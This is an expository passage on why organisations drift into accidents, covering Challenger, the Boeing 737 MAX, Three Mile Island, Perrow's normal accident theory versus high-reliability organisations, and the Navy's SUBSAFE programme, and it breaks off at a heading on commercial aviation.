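People notice when they are over budget or exhausted, but they may not learn where the limit of safe operation is until they have an accident. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of an accident from one in 10,000 jobs to one in 1,000. A crew that takes the shortcut 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. The crew saves time on every job and will probably see no evidence that the risk is ten times higher.

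One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors from the bridge. The company had turned down requests for an indicator light and was pressing crews to leave promptly. The bow was low in the water because the crew had taken on ballast so that the port's ramp could reach the upper car deck. The people who made these decisions worked in different places and were solving different problems. Ships in the same fleet had sailed with open doors at least five times before without sinking.

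Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes how a good safety record can also push an organisation towards an accident. When a campaign reduces incidents, staff become less alert and managers move money from safety to performance. Punishment can have a similar effect because it discourages people from reporting incidents that still happen. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth of that level.

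Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary of safe operation, but cost and workload pressures return when the campaign ends. Rasmussen therefore preferred to make the boundary visible and train people to recover when they get close to it. This is easier with a known hazard, such as an open ferry door, than with one that nobody has recognised.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

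Space shuttle engineers could see warning signs in the returning rocket boosters. Each booster consisted of several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Under the design, the gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of them. They investigated, concluded that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and the flights continued. They found more damage after later flights and judged it acceptable each time.

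The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). At first the damage was a departure from the design. When nothing bad followed, it became an expected result with an official limit, and slightly worse damage could then seem normal too. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the claim that, since the gas had burned only a third of the way to failure, the rings had a safety factor of three. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

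On the evening of 27 January 1986, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised NASA by teleconference against launching below 53°F (12°C). The coldest flight so far had launched at that temperature and had shown the worst leak past a ring. NASA managers replied that gas had leaked on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The company then withdrew its advice. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

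The engineers had suitable data but compared only the flights with damaged rings, some cold and some warm, and saw no clear pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about one in 300.

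*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the burden of proof had been reversed. NASA was supposed to launch only if its contractors could show that the shuttle was safe, but instead the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. When the evidence is thin, whoever has the burden of proof usually loses, so gaps in the data favoured a launch. The shuttle's record could not fill those gaps because, by the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss would still be consistent with losing one flight in eight.

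Vaughan concluded that most managers followed the rules and believed the launch was safe, although she had expected to find them knowingly breaking rules. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, emphasise that people often know about such dangers beforehand and that organisations fail to act for social, political and economic reasons. Both accounts can be true, because people can know that rings are burning without believing that they will fail. But the accounts suggest different remedies. Staff who have come to see a danger as normal need an outsider who will question the standard, while staff who see the danger but are ignored need the power to stop the launch.

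### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had given up several safe design principles while developing the aircraft, usually for reasons that seemed acceptable at the time.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with more efficient engines. Boeing could design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967. As Barkett and colleagues explain, refitting the 737 was faster and cheaper, and regulators could approve it as a variant, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

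The Boeing 737 MAX's new engines sat further forward and higher, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. An inherently safer design would have removed that tendency, but Boeing instead added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down. Competitive pressure favoured this choice, although keeping a familiar airframe also had safety advantages.

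Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if one sensor measured a steep nose angle and another measured strong acceleration, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests in 2016 revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. The software could also act again after the pilot corrected it. This conflicted with least privilege, because a fault could now do far more than the original task required. The schedule and the cost of redesign made a software change attractive, and Boeing judged each change acceptable by itself.

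MCAS now read only one of the aircraft's two nose-angle sensors on each flight. Comparing the two would have allowed a fail-safe that switched MCAS off when they disagreed, even without showing which was wrong. Boeing added this fail-safe after the crashes and limited how often MCAS could act. The company had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, so it did not treat the single sensor as a potential cause of catastrophe. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds. Boeing benefited from the optimistic assumption because it had an incentive to avoid new pilot training.

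Boeing also withheld safety information. It persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, but the officials who agreed knew only about the earlier, weaker version. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and was slow to tell the FAA and pilots.

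The last principle was separation of duties. The FAA lacked the staff to check everything itself, so much of the certification work was done by Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator while working for the company whose product they were checking. According to Barkett and colleagues, congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. Boeing argued that a similar flight-control system already worked well on its KC-46 military tanker, but the tanker's system used more than one sensor, and Kroll and colleagues report that pilots did not learn about key differences in the MAX version.

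After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Indonesian investigators also found other causes, including a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance records. The day before the first crash, another crew had survived the same malfunction in the same aircraft, but their report left out important details.

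### The systemic factors

These cases suggest seven systemic factors: competitive pressure, the cost of safety measures, incentives, the flow of bad news, the independence of oversight, regulation and safety culture. To see how much one factor can matter, suppose a plant has 1,000 routes to disaster, each with a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year, for a total risk of about 1% a year. Blocking one route removes a thousandth of that risk. If overworked staff make every route twice as likely, the total risk doubles, including the risk from routes that nobody has listed.

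A systemic factor can also be a common cause that weakens several protections at once. If a tight deadline makes a designer and a reviewer each miss 30% of faults instead of 10%, the share of faults that gets past both rises from 1% to 9%, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent.

Competitive pressure makes delay expensive, so staff have to justify the time they spend on each test, review and redesign. The cost of safety measures can create the same pressure without a competitor. On NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which had no rival, a fixed budget left too few engineers to check each other's work. Safety measures that take less time and money help in both cases, because people are more likely to use them under pressure.

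Incentives determine how people spend their time. A manager whose job is to close concerns will close them, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management can become an end in itself, with people completing the procedure without reducing the risk. Whether anyone can correct the mistake then depends on how bad news travels. An organisation that punishes people for reporting problems will learn less about every kind of fault, as the drop in near-collision reports suggests.

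Regulation sets a minimum standard that competitors cannot undercut, and independent oversight makes that standard harder to ignore. Extensive rules do not guarantee independent oversight. The Boeing 737 MAX was subject to many rules, but Boeing did much of the checking itself. Regulators also treat variants of an existing aircraft more leniently than new designs, which gave Boeing a reason to play down a difference between the MAX and earlier 737s, although this leniency is sensible when the variants are similar. The amount of regulation therefore matters less than what it encourages companies to do.

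Safety culture affects the many decisions that no rule covers, such as whether a technician asks to repeat a test after fixing the wiring. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* adds public pressure and the habit of answering organisational problems with more technology as further factors. The factors are hard to rank from individual cases because they cause one another. For instance, a tight deadline can weaken a culture that would otherwise have resisted it.

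### Are these causes only visible in hindsight?

A list of factors drawn only from disasters may describe ordinary organisations rather than dangerous ones. Investigators look for pressure, silence and compromise after an accident, and most organisations have all three. Mars Pathfinder was also cheap by the standards of its time, but it landed safely in 1997. Regulators had delegated work to aircraft manufacturers for decades while flying became safer.

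To tell whether schedule pressure is linked to major accidents, we need to compare organisations that had one with similar organisations that did not. Suppose 90% of those that had an accident were under severe schedule pressure. If only 30% of the others were, finding such pressure in an organisation would multiply the estimated odds of an accident by 0.9/0.3, or three. If 85% of the others were, it would raise the odds by only about 6%. Case studies usually supply only the first percentage. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how these processes work, but not how often they end in failure.

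Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the O-rings in order, from documents written at the time, to recover what the engineers knew and how they saw the evidence. This method protects against judging them by the outcome, and it led her to give up her original theory of misconduct. She also argued that mistakes and disasters are by-products of normal organisations, so her theory predicts the same conditions in places without accidents. That makes the theory harder to refute and less useful for predicting the next disaster.

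A second shuttle accident later came closer to a test. Foam from the fuel tank had struck shuttles on many flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 foam damaged *Columbia*, and another seven astronauts died. Vaughan worked with the investigation board, which concluded that NASA had repeated much of the pattern she had described seven years earlier. The repetition is suggestive, but we can't tell from it how many other agencies have the same pattern without having such an accident.

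Leveson replies that engineers can ask, before an accident, which states of the system are dangerous, what keeps the system out of them and who would notice if that protection weakened. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper from her research group at MIT, accepts that people usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident. She recommends that investigators ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, instead of listing what the person should have done.

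Her reply is convincing for weaknesses that people can check for before an accident. An engineer could have seen that MCAS relied on one sensor before either crash happened, or that nobody had repeated the leg test before the Mars landing. Her reply is less convincing for broad conditions such as competitive pressure, because estimating their effect on the probability of an accident still requires comparing organisations.

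Barkett and colleagues propose one such comparison for AI companies' safety policies, which can be made without waiting for an accident. If an organisation is learning, its rules should change when new safety information arrives, whereas if it is drifting, they should loosen when a competitor moves or a deadline approaches. Outsiders can check when the rules changed wherever the rules and their revisions are public.

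## Are accidents in complex systems inevitable?

Leveson is confident that engineers can find weaknesses before an accident, whereas Charles Perrow thought that accidents in some systems were inevitable. He developed this view while studying the Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission on it. Researchers at Berkeley replied by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and Leveson later criticised both sides.

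### Perrow's normal accidents

Nothing that people build or run is perfect, so engineers add backups and alarms. These cope with most single failures. Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that the danger comes from two or more small failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. He calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, not that they happen often.

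Two properties make a system prone to them. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see or foresee. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a strange reading in the second. The other is tight coupling, which lets trouble spread quickly because the steps must follow a fixed order and nobody can pause them. Perrow placed industries on a chart with these properties as its two axes:

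| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

When a dam breaks, the damage spreads at once, but anyone can see what has happened. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, the operators may not understand what is going wrong and may have no time to work it out.

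Systems with both tight coupling and complex interactions also create a dilemma about who should make decisions. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole plant, but complex interactions require local control because only the operators close to a fault can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both kinds of control.

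### Three Mile Island step by step

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air system that operated some valves. The turbine shut down automatically. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor's own water, so it grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction, but the fuel went on producing heat. Three emergency pumps started, but the valves on their pipes were closed, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes.

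The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds. It stuck open, and no one noticed because the panel light was misleading. As the pressure fell, two more pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor.

The operators judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally has steam at the top. That level was high and rising. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. About a minute later, the water in the reactor started to boil. The steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressuriser, so the level there rose further while the reactor was losing water.

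After about an hour the main cooling pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off to protect them. Someone closed a backup valve two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted. Very little radiation escaped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the average dose to people in the area was about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

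Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the feedwater pumps, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The operators could easily have handled any of them separately. The President's Commission concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow objected that the operators' main "error" became one only in hindsight. Some of the manufacturer's experts had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressuriser. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the emergency water flowing. This proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the instructions were revised back towards the old ones.

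### Was Three Mile Island really unavoidable?

Other researchers blame poor management, especially a failure to pass on information, and Perrow's own account contains strong evidence for this view. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve before the core suffered any damage. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and recommended warning every plant with similar equipment. His memo circulated within the company for more than a year, and the warning went out only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

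Perrow replies that warnings are easy to recognise only afterwards. American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the manager who had neglected the memo said that other matters had seemed more urgent. This explains well why organisations miss vague warnings, but it is less convincing here, because the memo described an accident that had already happened and said what to tell the operators. The closed emergency valves, one of Perrow's four failures, mattered little except that they added to the confusion. This accident was probably preventable, although preventing it would not have shown that the plant was free of other unexpected interactions.

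In 1981 Perrow predicted another 16 or so serious accidents or near-accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. He equated those five years with 400 years of operation by a single reactor, so he was predicting one event per 25 reactor-years. The forecast is hard to score because he didn't define a near-accident. No American commercial reactor has since had a worse accident than Three Mile Island.

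Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, and should scale others back or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. In 2001 he complained that there was no engineering reason to keep pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants, where a power failure could set them off. He also thought organisation made some difference. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he believed normal accidents were less likely where employees had strong representation.

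Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. He wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. If he is right, better management could have prevented some of the worst accidents in the industries he thought most dangerous.

### Organisations that rarely fail

The Berkeley group asked why some organisations, which it called high-reliability organisations, had so few accidents when Perrow's theory implied they should have more. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in American air traffic control, on the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company whose network included the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

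Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that, of all the activities they studied, flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea took place "under the most extreme conditions in the least stable environment". The work was so complex that nobody on the ship could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The crew divided the work among small groups that kept in constant contact and checked each other. For example, at least three people controlled the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and a senior officer watched over them.

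The carriers also offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Rochlin and colleagues found that daily work was flexible, although they had expected a military ship to run strictly by the rules, with orders passing down a steep hierarchy. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing without asking permission. An organisation could therefore be centralised on paper and for most purposes, yet give authority to whoever saw the danger.

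Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, explained such performance by what people did from moment to moment, which they called collective mindfulness. Weick and Sutcliffe's well-known list has five habits:

- *Preoccupation with failure.* Staff treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger problem.
- *Reluctance to simplify.* They don't settle for the most familiar explanation. At Three Mile Island the pipe below the relief valve was far too hot, but the operators put this down to a leak they already knew about.
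- *Sensitivity to operations.* People in charge keep track of what is actually happening, not just what the plan says.
- *Commitment to resilience.* Staff practise recovering from errors as well as preventing them.
- *Deference to expertise.* In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

This is the most hopeful of the theories, since managers can encourage good habits in a plant they can't afford to rebuild. But the habits can disappear quickly. In February 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), two crew members failed to question their captain although their jobs required it, and the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. The researchers also studied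 only parts of larger organisations. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, points out that flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's many tasks and may not represent the whole ship.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, so this was where high-reliability theory was most likely to hold.

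Sagan found a long series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a military centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made it sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

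Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted this record better. He also strengthened the theory by adding that people in a complicated system can attend to only a few of its problems, and that the groups inside it protect their own interests. According to Perrow, these interests made training less effective and often kept the armed forces from learning from accidents.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that a reader could take Sagan's cases as proof of luck or of a robust system. How each incident ended is better evidence than how many there were. An incident supports high-reliability theory if a planned safeguard stops the trouble. It supports Sagan if the outcome depends on chance, such as an officer happening to reach the runway in time, although a defender of high reliability could call the officer's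 quick thinking resilience.

### Can backups make things worse?

Sagan's other main argument was that redundancy, which the Berkeley group had counted among the strengths of the organisations it studied, can do harm. Backups can also be less useful than they appear, because a single cause can disable several of them at once.

Backups add complexity, and with it new ways to fail. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also hide faults, because nobody has a reason to look for a broken part while the system keeps working, and because two inspectors may each rely on the other to be thorough. Finally, backups encourage people to take risks. NASA's managers believed that *Challenger* would survive a cold launch even if the first O-ring failed, because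 there was a second.

A simple calculation shows how the added complexity can outweigh the protection. Suppose each safeguard fails to stop an accident with probability p, and each has a small probability c of causing one. With n independent safeguards, the chance of disaster is approximately

pⁿ + nc

If each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, and a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accident itself, two safeguards give a risk of about 12 in 100,000 and three give about 3 in 100,000. A fourth raises the risk to 4 in 100,000, because it prevents almost no further accidents but can cause one itself. The best number of safeguards therefore depends on how likely each is to cause an accident, which is hard to estimate before one does.

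Leveson and colleagues agree with most of this but think Perrow drew too strong a conclusion from it. He assumed that attempts to make a complex system safer would add complexity. Backups often do, but engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling, all of which can reduce complexity. Differently shaped plugs, for instance, stop a technician from connecting the wrong wires and add nothing to monitor.

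### Leveson's reply to both camps

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's terms are too loose to test his theory well. He gives examples of complexity and coupling but doesn't measure them, and he treats all systems in an industry as alike. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory fit the accident record even if it were wrong.

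Leveson and colleagues also argue that the accident record doesn't fit Perrow's theory well. Aircraft and nuclear weapons sit in the most dangerous corner of Perrow's chart but have had few accidents, while mining and manufacturing have had many. Part of this objection is mistaken, because their examples of dangerous manufacturing are refineries and chemical plants, and Perrow himself put chemical plants in the dangerous corner. He also said that most mining accidents come from the failure of a single part, and his theory isn't meant to explain those. The low accident rate of aircraft is harder to reconcile with his theory.

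The high-reliability researchers also have trouble with definitions. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley group, proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that this definition excludes almost no organisation, because a hazardous operation could fail at any second. An organisation with a fatal accident every week could still qualify. Safety researchers should instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

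A more serious objection is that the praised organisations had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini wrote that the staff knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". The organisations' technology changed slowly, whereas after two decades NASA was still trying to understand why foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank. The organisations could also slow down. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In wartime, the captain would have to weigh the crew's safety against the mission.

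Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how aircraft pass between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow says much the same, so air traffic control supports his advice to loosen coupling more than it supports the claim that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

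When Rochlin and colleagues describe a carrier's environment as unstable, they mean that conditions on deck change by the minute. This is compatible with the picture of carriers above, which concerns the basic methods of launching and landing aircraft. Those methods have changed only a few times in 75 years, and a crew can become very good at handling fast changes of a familiar kind. The objection is weaker for Pacific Gas and Electric, since its Diablo Canyon plant was the sort that Perrow feared most.

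Leveson and colleagues also question how far managers should copy aircraft carriers in letting people on the spot make decisions. A sailor who cancels a landing almost always makes things safer, because the sky around the ship is usually empty. But at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local decisions are safe when the system's designers have ensured that they will be, or when the person deciding can see the whole situation.

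In their view, both camps also confuse reliability with safety. Reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated time between failures of 10,000 years. No part failed in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, so reliable habits alone would not prevent a loss like it.

Leveson argues that complexity and coupling are choices. Nuclear reactions may be hard to control, but two reactors can differ greatly in how quickly problems spread. Perrow partly agreed, since he mentioned reports that Canadian reactors were more forgiving than American ones, though less efficient. Simpler and more loosely coupled designs often cost more or do less, so people have to decide how much performance they will give up.

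Making safety a priority may take less time and money than managers expect. Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo so much work, and greatly reduced safety. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from the researchers' own model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of real projects.

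### The forest and the firebreaks

The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle found another reason why efficient systems may be fragile. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they imagine a forester who wants as many trees as possible to survive a fire. The forester plants trees on a grid and leaves some squares bare as firebreaks. A spark then lands somewhere and burns every tree connected to the one it hits.

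If a forester plants trees at random, they join into one cluster once the forest is dense enough, and a single spark can burn most of it. A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better by dividing those areas into small patches and leaving large patches where sparks are rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, this method left more than 90% of the grid covered with trees on average.

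Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch sizes for a version of this model. If p is the chance of a spark at a given place, then on flat ground the area of the patch there should be proportional to

p^(−2/3)

Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should be 100 times larger.

Suppose that 99.9% of sparks land in the half of a forest near a road and 0.1% in the remote half. The forester makes each patch near the road 0.1% of the forest and each remote patch 10%. The average loss from a spark is

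0.999 × 0.1% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 0.11%

The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into equal patches of about 0.33%. Then hikers start lighting campfires everywhere, and sparks become equally likely in both halves:

| | Average loss with the expected sparks | Average loss with evenly spread sparks |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tuned to the road | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% |

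Tuning cuts the usual loss by two-thirds, but makes the loss 15 times as large when the sparks change. Years of records from before the campfires would show only the benefit. The tuned forest is also sensitive to construction mistakes, since a single tree in a firebreak can let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle call this combination of high performance, resistance to expected shocks and extreme sensitivity to unexpected ones "highly optimized tolerance".

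Fixing a system's known failures can leave it fragile in the same way as the forest. This happens when the fix takes protection away from elsewhere, or when people use the improved record as a reason to run the system harder; the fix itself does no harm. Each fix reduces the number of incidents, which makes the system look safer in general. A team that moves all its testing to last year's failures should therefore expect fewer incidents of those kinds, but should not treat the improvement as evidence about failures it has never seen.

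Carlson and Doyle's remedy is to "back off" from the highest yield and keep some spare firebreaks. Newman and colleagues calculated how much yield this might lose. They assumed a forester who disliked large losses, so that losing the whole forest counted as infinitely bad. In their simulation, the average yield fell only from 90.4% to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a stronger dislike, and the largest fires became much rarer. They expected such a forest also to cope better with changed sparks and faulty firebreaks, but did not test this. They warned that the loss of yield could be greater in other models.

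Carlson and Doyle never meant the model to describe real forests. Newman and colleagues found that the simple model predicted a quite different pattern of fire sizes from the one in real data. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, a later paper that Carlson and Doyle contributed to, reports that historical fire records agree with a version of the theory. The review *Effectiveness of firebreaks* reports that real firebreaks also become less dependable in extreme fires, whereas the model's barriers always hold unless someone builds them wrongly. The model is best taken as a demonstration that low average losses and fragility can have the same cause, and it does not show how fragile any particular industrial plant is.

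### What would settle the dispute?

Calling accidents "inevitable" leaves out how often they happen, which is part of the disagreement. Any accident with a fixed annual chance above zero will happen eventually. If each of 100 plants has a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 40 years is 98%. If the annual chance is one in 10,000, it falls to 33%. Perrow could call the accident normal in both cases, but a government deciding whether to build the plants would care a great deal about the difference.

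Both camps agree that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely and that backups have limits. They disagree about how much good management can achieve in a system that remains complex and tightly coupled. To test this, researchers would need to measure both properties from a plant's design, before looking at its accident record, and then compare well-run and badly run plants with similar hazards. If good management greatly reduced accidents even in the most complex plants, that would support high-reliability theory. If it helped only in simpler plants, that would support Perrow's view of the most complex ones. Perrow cites a study of petrochemical plants by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory, but comparing plants by complexity alone can't show how much management helps.

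The case for high-reliability theory would also be stronger if the organisations it praises stayed as safe after losing their advantages, for instance when an aircraft carrier goes to war or air traffic control adopts unfamiliar technology. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in war and peace but found none.

Leveson's position depends on whether redesign works at an acceptable price. If plants with simpler, more loosely coupled designs had far fewer serious accidents than others that make the same product, the danger would lie in the design rather than the technology. Perrow's pessimism would still be justified, despite the existence of a safer design, if owners kept tightening the coupling again to recover the lost efficiency.

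## Have better design and organisation reduced catastrophes?

Several industries have changed both their machines and their organisations after a disaster, so their later safety records give some idea of whether such changes work. The best evidence comes from American submarines, commercial aviation and American nuclear power. All three became safer, but other things changed at the same time.

### Submarines after the loss of the Thresher

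On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, and all 129 people on board died. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's likely explanation. A pipe joint burst and let seawater into the engine room, where it short-circuited electrical equipment. The reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes. During the last overhaul, inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's 3,000 or so brazed joints with ultrasound, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on the submarine were substandard.

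Experts still dispute the cause. Some acoustic specialists argue that a leak at that depth would have been very loud, and recordings of the sinking contain no such noise (Cox, 2018, *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*).

The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. It aims only to keep water out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Workers must produce "objective quality evidence" for each job, such as a signed weld record or a test result, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine. Nobody can certify the work without this evidence, even if it was done well.

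Three separate offices take part in certification. Programme managers handle cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and the safety office carries out audits. Any of them can stop the process over an unresolved problem. A manager who is behind schedule therefore can't waive a technical rule. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

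Sullivan reported that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board and had no SUBSAFE certificate. No certified submarine had sunk when Cox compiled his list in 2018.

That comparison makes SUBSAFE look more effective than the evidence warrants. Many of the early losses involved primitive boats or happened during the Second World War. Cox lists three submarines that sank while in service between the end of the war and April 1963, about one every six years, so losses had already become rarer. Of these, only the *Thresher* seems to have sunk because of the kind of defect that SUBSAFE targets. One of the others had a battery explosion, and the other lost power before a ship rammed it.

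Four submarines have sunk in service since the war, three of them before SUBSAFE. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, there would be about a 5% chance of at least three of the four sinking in those first 17 or 18 years. This figure makes the evidence for SUBSAFE look a little stronger than it is, because the Navy started the programme in response to a loss, so the "before" period was bound to end with one. If the *Thresher* is excluded, the chance of at least two of the other three sinking in that period is about 15%. The number of sinkings is consistent with SUBSAFE having a large benefit but can't establish it.

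As a rough comparison, Cox lists six Soviet and Russian submarines that sank in service between 1970 and 2000, so submarines had not become safe everywhere. But five of the six losses began with a fire, an explosion or a collision, which SUBSAFE does not try to prevent. SUBSAFE might still have helped some of those crews reach the surface. USS *San Francisco* was able to surface after hitting an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005, though one man died and the bow was badly damaged.

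A more direct argument for SUBSAFE, and the best one, is that it targeted a known weakness. Inspectors had found bad joints on the *Thresher*, and the new rules required proof that every such joint was good. The Navy also kept checking whether people followed the rules. In the mid-1980s, after more than 15 years without losing a submarine, reviewers learned from audits and smaller incidents that people had become complacent and lax, and tended to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

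### Commercial aviation

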